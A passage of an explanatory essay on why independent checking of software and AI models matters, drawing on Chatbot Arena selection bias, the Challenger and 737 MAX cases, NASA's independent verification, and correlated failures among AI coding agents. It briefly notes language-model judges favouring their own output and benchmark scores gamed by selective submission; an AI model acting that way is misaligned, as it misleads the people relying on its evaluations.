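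A change of population cannot explain the gap between the identical copies, because they faced the same kind of voters in the same month. The problem was selection, which remained even though an outsider ran the test. An outside tester does not protect buyers from this error if the builder decides which results they see.

Companies with more models on the Arena leaderboard also receive more of its users' requests, which they could use for training. In a separate experiment, Singh, Nan and colleagues trained models on data mixtures with different shares of Arena data. Raising that share from zero to 70 per cent increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from similar requests, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but the models improved little on other tasks. The models did get better at answering the sort of request that Arena users make, but anyone who took the score as a measure of general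 ability would be misled.

### When designers evaluate their own tools

Psychiatrists and prison staff use standard tools to estimate how likely a person is to commit violence or another offence. Like the loan model, these tools turn facts about a person into a prediction that somebody can later check. Some designers have published studies of how well their own tools predict, and independent researchers have studied the same tools.

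Singh, Grann and Fazel (2013), in *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?*, compared studies of nine widely used tools by the tools' designers with studies by other people. They collected 83 studies, covering 104 samples and 30,165 people. For each sample they calculated a diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that the tool flagged a person who later offended, divided by the odds that it flagged a person who did not. A ratio of 1 would mean that the tool was useless. The average was 6.22 when a designer was among a study's authors and 3.08 when none was.

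The designers' ratio is about twice as high, but this does not make the tools look twice as accurate. If a tool flags half of the people who never reoffend, a ratio of 3.08 means it flags about 75 per cent of those who reoffend, and a ratio of 6.22 means it flags about 86 per cent.

One possible explanation is that the designers are biased. They may earn money from manuals and training, and may be reluctant to publish a study in which their tool did badly. None of the 25 studies by a tool's designers or translators disclosed that connection as a conflict of interest.

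Another explanation is that designers use their tools properly. They know the manual and may train staff better, so their results could be accurate for careful users and too optimistic for everyone else. Singh, Grann and Fazel found no sign that staff training explained the gap, although many studies reported too little about training to settle the question.

The two groups also studied different people and outcomes. Three-quarters of the designers' samples dealt only with violent offending, compared with 42 per cent of the independent ones. A tool designed to predict violence may do worse at predicting theft. The independent results also varied far more than chance would explain, while the designers' results did not. One would expect this difference if outsiders had tried the tools in a wider range of settings.

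Singh, Grann and Fazel tried to separate these explanations by adjusting for the type of offending and the samples' average age and ethnic make-up. After the adjustment, the designers' advantage was no longer clearly significant (p = 0.08). The estimated advantage rose slightly but became less certain, which is unsurprising with only 12 samples from designers. The measured population differences therefore do not account for the advantage in this analysis, but there is too little data to rule them out.

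The result also depends on who counts as flagged. The main analysis included people at moderate or high risk. When the researchers counted only those at high risk, they found no clear difference between designers and outsiders, so the finding is suggestive at best.

Earlier reviews had disagreed about whether there was a gap between designers' and outsiders' results. One found a gap for three tools. Another, by Harris, Rice and Quinsey, found that designers and outsiders got similar results, but all three had helped to design two of the tools, and they gave no statistical test for their conclusion. They may still be right, but their review would do little to reassure a reader already worried about designers judging their own tools.

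A hospital deciding whether to buy a tool may not need to know which explanation is right. It should expect results closer to the independent average unless it resembles the designers' test sites. The explanation matters more to someone trying to fix the problem. If designers select favourable results, somebody else should decide which results get published. If the population has changed, an independent evaluator using the designers' old data would get the same results as the designers, so the hospital should test the tool on its own patients.

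### What builders can do without a new team

Several remedies need only a change in how builders work. The simplest is to tell them to look for failures. The 2018 review of cognitive biases cites a study in which people were told to look for evidence both for and against an idea. After this instruction, the share who showed a bias towards their own side fell from 50 to 27.5 per cent.

A method for choosing tests may work better than good intentions. In equivalence partitioning, the builder divides all possible inputs into groups that the software should treat alike, and tests at least one input from each. For the income box, the groups might be ordinary amounts, zero, negative numbers, text and a blank. A data scientist who wrote this list would have to test the blank box even if it seemed unlikely to cause trouble. In *TDDHQ*, Causevic, Punnekkat and Sundmark (2013) combined this method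 with writing tests before code, and developers' tests improved noticeably in a first evaluation. Equivalence partitioning can still miss a group that nobody thinks of, such as incomes in the wrong currency.

Builders can also commit to a plan before they see any results, which researchers call preregistration. Besides the 3 per cent limit, the data scientists would write down the period over which they will count defaults, how many versions they will test and when they will exclude a record. They could still investigate a surprising result, but a reader could see that they had departed from the plan. The researchers interviewed for *Researcher Bias in Software Engineering Experiments* (2020) suggested going further, by having journals review a planned experiment before anyone runs it. They had no proof of how common bias was in their field, but they thought people who had developed something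 might unknowingly steer an experiment towards the result they expected.

NIST recommends part of such a plan in its Playbook. Organisations should define acceptable limits for a system's performance, record why they chose each measure, and list the measures they considered but did not use. The list is useful because a team that calculates eight measures and reports only the best one has the same problem as a team that tests eight versions. However, a plan cannot correct a mistaken assumption that it contains. If the data scientists preregister a twelve-month period for a five-year loan, they will still run the wrong test when they follow the plan.

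Hidden test data deals with leaks and lucky winners more directly. Somebody outside the development team keeps a set of cases that the builders never see. The builders use their own data to choose the best of their ten versions, and the keeper of the hidden data tests only that one. The luck that raised the winner's score to 81.9 per cent on the builders' data doesn't carry over to the hidden data, where the same version would average 80 per cent. This approach requires more data. If the team has only 1,000 questions and hides half of them, the standard error of the final score rises from 1.3 to 1.8 points.

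A hidden test gives less protection if builders can retake it. A team that submits ten versions, sees every score and releases the winner is again choosing a version to suit the test, even though it never saw a question. Singh, Nan and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit each company to a few versions at a time, perhaps three. The bank could take a similar approach by allowing one final test of each release and recording every attempt.

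Keeping test data secret has drawbacks. If the keeper of the data has marked some correct answers as wrong, the builders cannot point this out. Builders can also learn the style of a test without seeing its contents. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), on the risks of evaluation by organisations that keep parts of their tests private, warns that models can become too closely fitted to the formats and subjects popular on Chatbot Arena.

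A public body could hold the test data for many builders at once. In July 2026 NIST unveiled the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that will provide exclusive data for grading models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). If builders cannot train on that data, their models' scores should be easier to trust and compare. The platform's usefulness will depend largely on how often a company can submit a model and whether NIST publishes disappointing results.

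But no national test will show how a loan model performs on one bank's applicants. NIST advises organisations to assess whether measurements from one setting hold in another, and to look for pockets of failure that an average can hide. Suppose seasonal workers make up 5 per cent of the people the loan model approves, and 12 per cent of them default, compared with 2.6 per cent of everyone else it approves. The overall default rate would still be only 3.1 per cent. The bank's own data scientists could discover this in an afternoon by calculating the rate for each group, but only if they thought seasonal workers might be different.

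None of these methods would reveal that a data scientist had misread "in the past year", but the bank could find out without a validation team. Before anyone wrote the software, it could ask a loan officer to make up twenty applications and write down what the software should do with each. If the data scientist disagreed about an applicant who had missed three payments since January, they would discover that the phrase was ambiguous.

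## Does pressure to release change what testers report?

Pressure to release matters when somebody sees or suspects a problem and the launch date gives them a reason to do less about it. This differs from the case of a data scientist who misreads a specification and doesn't know that anything is wrong. Investigators of the Challenger accident and the Boeing 737 MAX described this kind of pressure in detail, but the evidence from AI companies is much thinner.

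### How a deadline can change a test

Suppose the bank has promised to put its loan model into service on 1 June, and in mid-May a tester starts to suspect that the model does badly on seasonal workers. There are several ways the deadline could keep that suspicion from reaching the people who decide on release.

The head of lending could narrow the test by leaving seasonal workers for a later version. The National Research Council noted that the scope of checking often depends on funds and the consequences of missing a launch date. It saw critical deadlines and large software changes as reasons to check more, but said that deadlines and tight budgets can push managers to check less. Managerial independence should prevent this, provided the checkers also have the money to examine what they choose.

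The bank could instead shorten the test. Suppose one application in 5,000 triggers a fault, and the testers can examine 1,000 applications a day. In ten days they have an 86 per cent chance of seeing the fault, but in two days the chance is only 33 per cent. A tester who had two days could honestly report that the team found no serious faults. Financial independence does not change the launch date. Under the Council's definition, managerial independence lets the checkers set their own schedule only within the schedule of the whole project, so somebody also needs the power to delay the release.

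A tester might also soften the report, writing that results "varied somewhat by occupation" when 12 per cent of seasonal workers had defaulted. Managerial independence helps prevent this, as does financial independence if the tester fears for the team's funding. An outside auditor who hopes to be hired again may have a similar worry.

Finally, a middle manager who decides that the team has dealt with a problem might not pass on a frank report about it. Checkers can prevent this by reporting to senior management and the builders at the same time, which is part of managerial independence. Having their own budget would make little difference to this problem.

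### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas leaked through. Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed that part of the shuttle programme.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident used testimony to reconstruct the evening before the launch. Forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. Thiokol's engineers worried that cold, stiff O-rings would be slow to seal the joint. At a teleconference with NASA that began at about 8.45 pm, they recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. Joe Kilminster, who ran the booster programme at Thiokol, said he could not recommend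 a launch.

NASA's managers objected. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, thought that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that NASA might have to wait until April to meet it. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private, and the discussion lasted about thirty minutes.

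During the break, two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Boisjoly testified that no engineer spoke in favour of launching, and that senior vice president Jerry Mason told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers then made the decision. Kilminster returned to the call and recommended launching, and when a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, nobody spoke.

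Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening, he said, he and his colleagues slipped into trying to prove that the motor would fail, and they couldn't. Soot had leaked past the O-rings most badly on the coldest flight, but some had also leaked on a flight at 75°F (24°C), and Boisjoly could not quantify the added risk. Under the usual requirement to show that a launch was safe, this evidence was a good reason to wait, but it was not enough to prove that the launch was dangerous.

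The managers at Marshall did not report the dispute to more senior managers. Late that night Mulloy and his manager, Stanley Reinartz, telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, about rough weather where ships were waiting to recover the boosters, but they did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy testified that people at his level had resolved the matter and that no launch rule required him to report it. Aldrich and the launch director, Gene Thomas, said they had not known about Thiokol's objections. Thomas said that NASA would not have launched below 53°F if it had known about them.

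The Presidential Commission found that Thiokol's management reversed its position at Marshall's urging, against its engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. The managers disputed parts of this account. Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider, Mason said NASA's remarks made little difference to his thinking, and Hardy said everyone on the call was free to speak.

Under pressure, Thiokol changed the conclusion it sent to NASA, but its engineers Boisjoly and Thompson did not change their opinion. A checker with direct access to Aldrich could have told him at 11 pm that the engineers still objected, whatever Thiokol's managers had decided. That call would have been easier for a checker who was financially independent of Thiokol and Marshall and so was not risking a contract.

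### Safety staff under the people they checked

NASA had safety staff who might have made such a call, but nobody invited them to the teleconference. The Presidential Commission noted that at Marshall, the director of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw the development of shuttle hardware. NASA's chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. One spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth.

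These offices also missed a warning in data that NASA already had. Inspectors had found only one O-ring problem in the main booster joints during the first nine flights, but more than half of the later flights had one. Nobody had assembled the data, which Marshall's quality director said "just jumps off the page" once somebody does. Marshall's safety workforce was shrinking while the number of flights rose, so a staff shortage may explain the missed warning better than reluctance to report bad news.

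The rules for reporting problems had also become weaker. Until 1983, Marshall had to tell the shuttle programme office about every problem with flight-critical hardware. A revision that year removed flight safety problems from the requirement. The safety director at Johnson Space Center, where the programme office was based, had submitted the change. He later described it as an attempt to streamline the system, and a fully independent safety director could have made the same mistake.

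In 1985, after serious O-ring damage on one flight, NASA imposed a launch constraint, a formal warning that a safety problem could justify refusing to launch. Mulloy, who managed the boosters, was responsible for both imposing and waiving the constraint, and he waived it for six flights in a row without Aldrich's knowledge.

The flight schedule made all of this harder. The shuttle flew nine missions in 1985, and NASA had scheduled 15 for 1986. The Presidential Commission said that commitments to customers "may occasionally have obscured engineering concerns". Some effects of the schedule involved no concealment. Many contract workers at the launch site worked 72 hours a week or more. Three weeks before the accident, fatigue contributed to a serious loss of liquid oxygen from another shuttle less than five minutes before its planned lift-off.

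Afterwards, NASA created a safety office whose head reported directly to the agency's Administrator. The separation was still incomplete seven years later. In 1993, the National Research Council found that the safety office at Johnson reported to the centre's director, not the shuttle programme, but got part of its money for independent checking from the programme.

### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

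Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Boeing had designed MCAS to act on a single sensor's reading, and most pilots did not know the software existed.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American aircraft, but it delegates some of the work to authorised representatives, who are employees of the manufacturer and check that designs comply with FAA rules. Boeing's representatives therefore had a duty to the FAA while Boeing paid their salaries.

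*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, documents four instances in which Boeing employees authorized to represent the FAA failed to serve its interests. In 2013 one of these employees agreed with a plan not to present MCAS as a new function, because Boeing feared that calling it new would raise costs and lead to more certification work and pilot training. The staff found no evidence that the employee told the FAA about the plan. Such a plan could narrow a review without anyone refusing to carry it out, since a regulator has less reason to examine something that looks like part of an older system.

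In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor readings and repeated activation of MCAS, both of which later contributed to the crashes. Colleagues dismissed the concerns or failed to investigate them thoroughly, and the representative did not pass them to the FAA. Boeing also withheld the result of a simulator test in which one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and found the condition "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. The committee's staff called withholding the result inexcusable but acknowledged that Boeing had no legal duty to share it.

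A whistleblower gave the committee the results of an internal Boeing survey from November 2016. More than 520 people in the delegation programme took part. Among the representatives who answered, 39 per cent said they had perceived undue pressure. Of these, 80 per cent had encountered it in more than one situation. The survey also found that 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting such pressure. Respondents mentioned heavy workloads, schedules, and confusion between their two roles.

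These figures do not show how often a representative changed a finding, because people can feel pressure and resist it. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told the committee that 97 per cent of employees in the survey understood how to report undue pressure. He also said that competition never took priority over safety. However, knowing how to report pressure is of limited use to the 29 per cent who feared the consequences of reporting it.

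According to Claims Journal (2020), the FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation in June 2019 and March 2020 about possible undue pressure on members of the delegation programme. A letter of investigation is not a finding that anyone broke a rule.

Edward Pierson, a senior manager at the plant that assembled the 737 MAX, warned Boeing in June 2018 that exhausted employees were bypassing established processes to keep to the schedule. He recommended halting production temporarily, but Boeing did not reduce it. The House Committee found no evidence that the specific production problems he identified contributed to either crash, so his account is better evidence of schedule pressure at Boeing than of its effect on the crashes.

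Managerial independence would have helped with some of the certification problems, because a representative who worked for the FAA could have reported the 2016 concerns without worrying about a Boeing manager's reaction. But a regulator's employees can also be afraid to report problems. In a draft survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff in 2020, 34 per cent gave fear of retribution as one reason employees do not report safety issues, and 49 per cent believed that safety concerns would not be addressed. FAA officials also described cases in which their managers overruled the agency's technical experts at Boeing's request.

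A draft internal FAA review after the first crash found that what Boeing had told the agency about MCAS complied with FAA regulations. AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* reports that when the committee published its conclusions, the FAA said its certification processes had consistently produced safe designs but promised to work on improvements. If Boeing did comply, the rules allowed a company to keep important test results from its regulator.

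### Shorter tests at AI companies

Much of the public evidence about AI companies comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test new models for dangers, when it had once given them months. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the company's testing. Testers had six months to examine GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

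OpenAI replied that automated tests and other efficiencies had reduced the time it needed. Its head of safety systems said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Both accounts could be true. An automated test can do in an hour what once took a person a week, if somebody already knows what to test for. It helps less with unexpected capabilities, which people may discover only by using a model for a long time. The anonymous accounts support the claim that OpenAI shortened its tests, but they do not show that anybody altered a result or that the shorter tests missed a particular danger.

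In the same month, the outside evaluator METR publicly reported that it had evaluated OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time and that more effort would probably reveal stronger performance. The disclosure did not make up for the lost testing time, but it helped readers judge how much weight to give the result.

Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that AI developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any outside assessment that uses non-public information. Developers usually give access under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and outsiders rarely learn whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. This is an argument about what companies can do, not a documented case of a company doing it. But if outsiders cannot tell when somebody has softened a report, the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that it rarely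 happens.

### The Pentagon's test office

Even an office independent of the builders can lose the means to do its work. In 1983 Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in the US Defense Department to oversee tests of major weapons under realistic conditions. The director approves test plans and reports the results to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. The armed services that want the weapons do not control the director, who therefore has much more managerial independence than Boeing's representatives had.

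In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. He also ended its contractor support. Hegseth said the office duplicated work done elsewhere in the department and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, said the cuts would damage oversight of the military.

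The order left the director's legal duties and the reports to Congress in place. But an office with half the staff will probably have to examine fewer weapons or spend less time on each, even if nobody tells it what to conclude. The cuts show that separating testers from the people who run a weapons programme does not protect them from the head of the whole department, though they do not show that Hegseth wanted more favourable reports. At our bank, a validation team that reported to the chief executive would be safe from the head of lending but could still lose half its staff if the chief executive wanted faster launches.

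### How common this is

The Challenger and 737 MAX cases cannot show how often pressure changes a report, because investigators examined them only after people had died. Managers may also overrule worried engineers before many launches that go well. Hardy testified that the Challenger teleconference was similar to discussions before many earlier flights, and the six flights for which Mulloy waived the O-ring constraint all returned safely. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to compare testers' drafts with the final reports on many projects, including those without accidents.

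The Boeing survey comes closest, because the company conducted it almost two years before the first crash. But it covers only one company and the people there who chose to answer, and it measures pressure, not whether anyone changed their findings.

Companies also have strong reasons to be careful. By September 2020 the 737 MAX had been out of service for 18 months, and Boeing at one point had about 400 new aircraft in storage. If its managers had foreseen this, they would surely have accepted a delay to redesign MCAS. The risk of lawsuits and a ruined reputation should make any company with a dangerous product more cautious, and an insurer can charge the company more if it has tested the product poorly.

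These costs may have less influence on the person who has to meet the deadline. A manager who delays a launch misses a target this quarter, while a lawsuit may come years later. The general manager and the chief engineer of the 737 MAX programme had both moved to other jobs at Boeing before the first crash.

Insurance may also do less to encourage caution in AI than in older industries. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues urged governments to settle insurers' requests about excluding AI-related risks from their policies. An insurer that does not cover a risk has little reason to ask how carefully a company tested for it.

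## Does a separate team find what the builders missed?

Freeing checkers from pressure does little good if they miss the same faults as the builders. One of the fullest public records on this question concerns the Space Shuttle's flight software. NASA paid an independent contractor to check it, and the shuttle programme's managers soon decided that the contractor was adding very little.

### Six recommendations out of 219

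One group at IBM wrote the shuttle's main flight software, and another checked it. In January 1988, after the Challenger accident, the National Research Council questioned whether the second group was independent enough. A House committee then called the lack of independent checking a serious deficiency. NASA thought its procedures were sound, but in May 1988 it agreed to pay Intermetrics, a company that had no part in developing the software, about $4 million a year to check it as well.

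GAO (1991), the audit office of the US Congress, found that NASA had adopted six of Intermetrics' 219 recommendations. NASA had judged that 133 were invalid or needed no change to the software, and had put off 29 minor ones about documentation and maintenance. The other 51 were still awaiting review. Shuttle managers told GAO that the problems Intermetrics found were either insignificant or ones NASA's own checks would have found. They planned to end this part of the contract in 1991 and spend the money elsewhere.

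Intermetrics did not contest NASA's decision on any of the recommendations, although it could have appealed to NASA headquarters. This supports the managers' view. But Intermetrics also did engineering work for the same managers, who were pleased with that work and planned to continue it, so the company had a reason not to challenge them.

GAO told NASA to keep independent checking and to put it outside the shuttle programme office's control. It based this largely on the generally accepted principle that software needs independent checking if an undetected error could kill people or destroy expensive equipment. That principle could not settle the managers' claim that the checkers were finding almost nothing of value.

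NASA needed to know how serious the checkers' best findings were, not just that six of their 219 recommendations led to immediate change. Engineers lose time reading the other 213, but finding a single fault that could destroy a shuttle would easily justify that time.

### The Council's answer

NASA asked the National Research Council to review the matter again. By 1992 the contract supported 24 people, down from 40, and cost $3.2 million a year, and NASA planned to end it that October. According to the Council's *Independent Verification and Validation for Space Shuttle Flight Software* (1992), the checkers had written or prompted 37 discrepancy reports, which are formal notices of software errors. Twelve concerned errors that could have destroyed a shuttle or killed its crew, however unlikely the circumstances. NASA's usual process had missed several errors of this kind.

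Four of the twelve involved the interaction between the main software and the backup software, which a different company, Rockwell, had written. One could have shut down all the main engines. If the crew had needed the backup while abandoning a launch, the other three could have killed them. IBM and Rockwell each had reason to concentrate on their own programs, and the Council thought people were more likely to miss errors in areas that were nobody's responsibility. Intermetrics had to examine how the two programs worked together, so part of its value may have come from this broader assignment, which NASA could in principle have given to somebody less independent.

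The Council also compared the cost of the checkers with the cost of losing a shuttle. A replacement cost about $2 billion, so the checkers would pay for themselves if they reduced the yearly chance of losing a shuttle by 1 in 625, even without counting the crew's lives. Nobody could measure such a small change in risk, and the Council said that an accurate assessment was impossible.

In its final report, published in 1993, the National Research Council repeated its conclusion that the shuttle's software process was "not adequate without IV&V" (independent verification and validation). NASA decided to keep the independent checkers permanently.

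The experts who made this judgement had seen the evidence, but NASA had asked them to consider the need for independent checking without evaluating how well Intermetrics did it. The Council found that restriction difficult because the case for keeping the checkers depended partly on their skill. The checkers were also not a complete safeguard. In May 1992, while they were still under contract, a fault from a recent software update nearly forced the crew of the shuttle Endeavour to abandon a satellite rescue.

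### Eleven years of defect records

*Defect evolution in a product line environment* (Zelkowitz and Rus, 2004) analysed the checkers' records from 1988 to mid-1999 and studied ten software releases in detail. The checkers had raised 777 issues. Most were minor ones that the crew would never notice, such as typos in documents or departures from programming style, but 164 were more serious.

| Outcome of the 164 more serious issues | Number |
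|---|---|
| No change needed | 64 |
| Question about the developers' testing | 20 |
| Software corrected | 25 |
| Change proposed for a later release | 55 |

About half of the serious issues therefore led to a change or a proposal for one. Zelkowitz and Rus say that 13 of these 80 issues were possible defects that could have endangered a mission, though one of their tables implies 14. The checkers found five of the most severe defects after the developers had finished their own checks and formally released the software to NASA. These are the clearest sign that the checkers found something the builders had missed. However, the software had up to a year of testing left, so somebody else might have found them before a flight.

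The checkers rarely ran tests themselves. They mostly read the requirements and judged the developers' tests, much as a validator would in the arrangement NIST recommends. Sometimes they found a condition in the requirements that no test seemed to cover, and the developers either ran the missing test or explained where they had already covered it. Validators at our bank would do the same job by asking why no test application had a blank income box.

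Builders still found most of the faults. Across the ten releases, the developers of the main software recorded 1,095 defects, while the checkers raised 51 of the more serious issues. The two counts are not quite comparable, and the checkers had only about 3 per cent of the software budget.

Nine errors of the most severe kind flew in software from before 1988, and only one flew afterwards, in code that never ran. But no similar programme went without checkers over the same years, so nobody can say how many errors would have flown without them. NASA also made many other changes after Challenger, and people had had longer to find errors in the older software. Zelkowitz and Rus accept that other improvements might have affected how early NASA found its errors, but they are confident that the checkers helped.

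Caution is also warranted because the checkers graded the severity of their own findings and because the NASA centre that managed independent checking funded the study.

### Projects with and without a separate team

A few researchers have compared projects that had separate checkers with projects that did not. Page's *Methodology Evaluation* describes a trial at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center around 1980. Page compared two satellite-support software projects that had a separate checking team with two similar earlier projects.

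Requirements errors, as a share of the errors found after coding began, fell by 84 to 90 per cent. But the finished software was no more reliable. Both projects with a separate team had more errors per line in operation than was usual for such software, and together they cost about 85 per cent more per line than the earlier pair. The checkers' own work explains only part of the extra cost, since it added 16 to 18 per cent to the development effort. Page also blames the time developers spent dealing with the checkers, "and some other problems".

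Page describes the trial as a first attempt in which the teams made many mistakes. Page expected a separate team to be worth its cost on larger projects and on flight software, which has to be more reliable. With only two projects on each side, one badly run project could account for much of the difference.

A NASA-funded study at Virginia Tech had a more favourable result. Two groups developed software from the same requirements, and only one had independent checkers. *Adding Value to the Software Development Process* reports that the group with checkers found its errors earlier, removed them faster and produced a much sturdier program. *Verification and Validation Without Independence* (Arthur and Nance, 2000) puts the detection a full phase earlier and the effort spent on removal at half the other group's. Arthur helped run the study and strongly advocates independent checking.

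This comparison is useful because both groups built the same thing, but there was only one group on each side, so the better result might have come from better programmers. The group with checkers also had extra people. To find out whether independence itself helps, researchers would have to give the other group's builders the same number of extra hours to check their own work.

From 1992, an independent team at Goddard with experience of satellite operations took over system testing from developers and combined it with the acceptance testing that used to follow. *Improving the Software Testing Process in NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory*, by Waligora and Coon, reports that the cost of each new line of code fell by 23 per cent across nine projects. The trial around 1980 had added a separate team's work to the existing work, whereas the 1992 change removed a partly redundant step.

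Errors reported during development also fell, from 2.8 to 1.5 per thousand lines. Waligora and Coon did not yet have enough records from the software's use in operation to tell whether it had improved or the new testers were overlooking faults.

Together, these studies suggest that a separate team is good at finding unclear requirements early, but it is uncertain whether users end up with fewer faults. The effect on cost seems to depend on whether the team replaces existing work or adds to it.

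### Why separate people make the same mistakes

Two people can overlook the same fault without speaking to each other. The best-known evidence comes from research on N-version programming, in which several programmers separately write the same program. A computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority answer. The method works very well if the versions fail independently, because two of them will then rarely be wrong on the same input.

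In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from a single specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to read radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program they had good reason to trust.

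Six of the 27 programs never failed, and each of the others was correct on more than 99 per cent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input much more often than if their failures had been independent, and on some inputs eight failed together.

Knight and Leveson had expected some shared failures, because people tend to make the same mistakes when they solve a difficult problem. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts had caused the most trouble. An unclear specification may explain some of the failures, but the researchers had already rewritten it to remove ambiguities found in an earlier experiment.

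This is indirect evidence about checking, since the students wrote programs and didn't review them. But a checker who works out the right answer to a test case has to solve much the same problem as the builder, and will probably find the same parts hard.

### How much a second checker adds

Suppose the bank's builders and its validators each miss a share m of the faults in the loan model. If their misses were independent, both would miss a share m². If their misses have a correlation of r, the share that both miss is

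m² + r·m(1 − m).

The second term comes from the definition of correlation. Whether a checker misses a given fault is a yes-or-no event with variance m(1 − m). Multiplying this variance by r gives the covariance, which is the amount by which the probability that both checkers miss the fault exceeds m².

With m at 20 per cent, the results are as follows.

| Correlation r | Faults that both miss | Share of the builders' misses that the validators find |
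|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 20% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

The validators are equally skilled in every row, missing 20 per cent of all faults. At a correlation of 0.5, however, they miss three times as many of the builders' mistakes as they would if the two teams' errors were independent.

A less skilled validator can be the better choice if their misses are less correlated with the builders'. If the builders miss 20 per cent of faults and a newcomer independently misses 40 per cent, together they miss 0.2 × 0.4 = 8 per cent. The builders and an equally skilled validator would together miss 12 per cent if their misses had a correlation of 0.5.

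Differences in difficulty are enough to produce a correlation this high. Suppose 80 per cent of the faults in the loan model are easy to spot, and each checker misses 5 per cent of them. The other 20 per cent are hard, and each checker misses 80 per cent of those. Overall each checker still misses 20 per cent. Even if their misses are independent within each group, both will miss

0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 13 per cent

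of all faults, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. The bank could put the validators in another building and forbid them to talk to the data scientists, and this figure would not change. It would fall only if the validators found different faults hard.

### AI that checks AI

Builders increasingly ask one AI model to review or test what another has written. This is cheap, and a company can easily buy the second model from a different developer. The second model adds less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first.

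Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents, programs that use a language model to write software. They had 23 models, including several each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, write a program in each of three languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. When these 48 were run on a million inputs, two or more failed on the same input 429 times. About 115 such cases would be expected if their failures were independent. Some pairs shared many failures even though different agents had written them in different languages.

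The researchers traced many of the shared failures to parts of the specification that were especially hard or ambiguous. Human programmers seem to have a similar problem. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes the shared failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment to programmers interpreting ambiguous specifications the same way, using the same design strategies and reasoning similarly. AI models may be more alike than people in these respects, because developers train them on much of the same text.

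Using several programs still helped. Ron and colleagues tried every group of three and took the majority's answer. A single program failed on average on 387 of the million inputs, and a group of three failed on 131. If the programs had failed independently, a group of three would have failed on fewer than one input.

About 68 per cent of the groups never failed, so for the average to be 131, the rest must have failed on about 416 inputs each, which is slightly worse than the average single program. Adding two more programs generally eliminated the failures if the programs did not share a fault, but made almost no difference if they did. A company that buys a second AI reviewer cannot easily tell whether it shares faults with the first.

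These results come from one small program and models that are no longer the newest. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes could be more alike if most of them occur in the hardest parts of a task.

A shared misreading is most likely when the same model writes both the software and its tests. A model that misread "in the past year" the way our data scientist did would probably write tests that matched its mistake. Writing the tests in a new session removes the model's record of its earlier reasoning, but its training may lead it to the same misreading.

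Some engineers have proposed testing safety-critical software by running two versions and treating an answer as correct whenever they agree. Knight and Leveson pointed out that this depends on the two rarely sharing a fault. A bank that compared two AI-written versions of its loan software this way would miss the errors on which both versions agreed, because it would investigate only the disagreements. Someone should also work out the right answer for a sample of applications on which the versions agree, with extra attention to the difficult ones.

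Language models that judge work also tend to favour their own output. If the bank asked a model to choose between a validation report the model had written and one by a loan officer, the model might choose its own for reasons unrelated to quality. Removing the names might not prevent this, since the model could still favour its own style or way of reasoning.

### Making the second checker different

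Superficial differences between teams may not be enough to keep them from making the same mistakes. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) studied the faults behind correlated failures and concluded that minor differences in how people develop software would do little to reduce such failures. Ron and colleagues likewise found that programs written in different languages shared failures. A bank that gives its validators a new computer system but the same specification should not expect them to find much that the builders missed.

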